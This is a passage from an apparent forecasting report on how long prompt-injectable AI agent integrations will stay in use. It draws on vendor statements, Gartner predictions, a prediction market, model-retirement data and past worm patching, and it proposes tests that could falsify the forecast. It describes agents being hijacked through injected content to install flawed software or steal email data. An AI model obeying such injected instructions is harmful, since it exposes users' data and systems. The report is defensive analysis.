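Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how long these integrations will last, but several predictions bear on it.

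OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it expects to work on the problem "for years to come". This statement supports the first condition and is fairly credible, because OpenAI was describing a weakness in its own product. OpenAI also expects the practical risk to fall, but even if it does, integrations that fail a strict test could still stay deployed for a long time.

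In April, Gartner (2026) predicted that a quarter of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents would exploit weak access control or prompt injection. Gartner assumes in both predictions that insecure agents will still be common. But the August prediction combines two kinds of weakness, so it could come true even if prompt injection became rare. Gartner also sells advice to companies that buy security products.

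The only probabilities tied to dates come from a play-money prediction market, *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*. Traders bet on when a leading model that anyone can download will reliably resist both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to make a model break its rules).

| By 1 January | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 22% |
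| 2027 | 51% |
| 2028 | 57% |
| 2029 | 76% |
| 2030 | 83% |

Hardly anyone had traded in this market, and its prices predate 2026. The 51% for January 2027 now looks much too high, because adaptive attackers can still hijack agents built on the best closed models. The market's standard is also looser than the forecast's. A model would count if it were about as hard to attack as Linux or Chrome, but an integration counts as remediated only if it is safe even when its model follows the attacker's instructions. The market could therefore resolve "yes" while every integration in the cohort is still prompt-injectable.

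### Could the lag be shorter?

Rapid churn is the weakest reason to expect this. The registry panel lost only 4% to 9% of its reachable servers in a month, far less than Padilla's three-day scans would suggest, and an integration in real use should last longer than either sample implies. The forecast's retirement rate already includes churn. Also, a person who replaces one insecure assistant with another leaves the cohort but is no safer.

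Automatic model upgrades look more promising. Newer models resist injection better, and a vendor can switch millions of users to them overnight. Everyone else often has to upgrade manually, as the late moves away from retired models show. Kim also found that in 93% of those moves, developers simply changed the model's name in place. The upgraded agents presumably kept the same tools and permissions, so they would be harder to hijack but could do as much damage if hijacked.

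This arguably makes the definition too strict. If an agent counted as fixed once its model resisted, say, 99.9% of attempts by a skilled attacker, hosted integrations might pass within a year or two, and the half-life would be much shorter. But as with any test score, a new method of attack could turn the pass into a failure.

AI coding assistants have so far done little to reduce delay. They contributed to 43% of the code changes that Kim matched to a retirement, but most of the changes still came late. The changes were usually trivial, with a median of six added lines for programs that only send prompts and 63 for those with tools or agents. The slow part seems to have been getting someone to notice and start. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of the changes were late both the first time and in later rounds, although the median delay fell from 45 days to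 22.

Insecure integrations could be fixed sooner if AI agents begin to maintain software without being asked. Such an agent could find a company's forgotten integrations, list what each one can reach, and propose tighter permissions. Of the reasons to expect a shorter lag, this seems the most likely to make the central forecast wrong. A person would still have to decide which messages the business needs to send, but responding to a specific proposal takes much less effort than starting from scratch.

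A major attack could have a larger and faster effect. After the Slapper worm, about 44% of the operators who were still vulnerable patched within weeks. In the central forecast, 68% of the cohort is left in December 2027. If an attack then had the same effect, fewer than 40% would be left by early 2028.

Such an attack is plausible. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. In the *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, eleven researchers predicted that an attacker would trick a coding agent into installing software with a known flaw, and eleven predicted data theft, for example through an email assistant. Both attacks would be harder to notice than a worm, and a company that did notice would have no patch to install, whereas Slapper's victims had one. The response would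 therefore probably be smaller than in 2002, unless the attack destroyed something that everyone could see.

### Could it be longer?

The lack of a patch leaves the flaw in place and also reduces the pressure on operators to act, because much of that pressure depends on a flaw having a CVE number and a fixed version. Scanners look for old versions, CISA sets deadlines for flaws in its catalogue, and managers count overdue fixes. Prompt injection in general has no CVE number and no fixed version, so an insecure mail assistant may never appear on anyone's list of things to fix.

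Lost function is probably the biggest obstacle to securing integrations that people actively use. Some internet customers in the quarantine study by Çetin and colleagues refused a fix for this reason, and a company would lose much more if its assistant could no longer read outside mail. The central forecast assumes that 10% of the remaining integrations become safe each year through restriction or redesign. If reluctance to lose function cut that rate to 2%, the half-life would rise from 21 months to about 27 months.

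Integrations without an owner are the hardest to reach. A supplier sends its shutdown notice to the account that created the access key, which Kim points out may belong to a contractor. Several developers learned that their model was gone only when their requests began to fail. A security warning would go to the same address and be easier to miss, because the agent would keep working.

### What would prove the forecast wrong?

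The most direct test is to sample at least 500 prompt-injectable integrations in real use now and check them again by 5 December 2027. Reviewers should determine whether a control outside the model prevents each possible harm, since attack success rates change with the attacker. Assuming no general fix has appeared by then, the forecast is wrong if fewer than 45% or more than 86% of the integrations are still running and prompt-injectable. With 500 integrations, the sampling error would be about four percentage points. Vendors and large companies have the necessary records, but an outsider would struggle to draw a fair sample.

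The panel of MCP servers can test the assumption that operators adopt design changes slowly. Wang and colleagues plan a third round for about 24 December 2026. At the rates they have measured so far, 45% to 72% of the servers that supported only the old version in November 2026 should still do so in November 2027. If the share is below 25%, and nobody has set a cut-off date, operators move much faster than the forecast assumes.

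Hosted assistants need a separate test. Under the forecast, no vendor is likely to make a major assistant safe for all its customers by the end of 2027 while still letting it read outside mail, search private files and send messages without asking the user each time. If a vendor does this, and the assistant passes the check when an attacker controls its model, a usable general fix exists and the first condition no longer applies.

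Model suppliers could settle how long forgotten agents last, because their logs show which accounts were still using a model in its final week and which of those sent no successful request in the next six months. If suppliers published these figures by the end of 2027 and most of the unattended agents had stopped for good, the long tail in the worked example would be closer to 4% than to 17%. If most had kept running because the supplier redirected their requests to a newer model, forgotten agents could last for many years, as forgotten controllers do.
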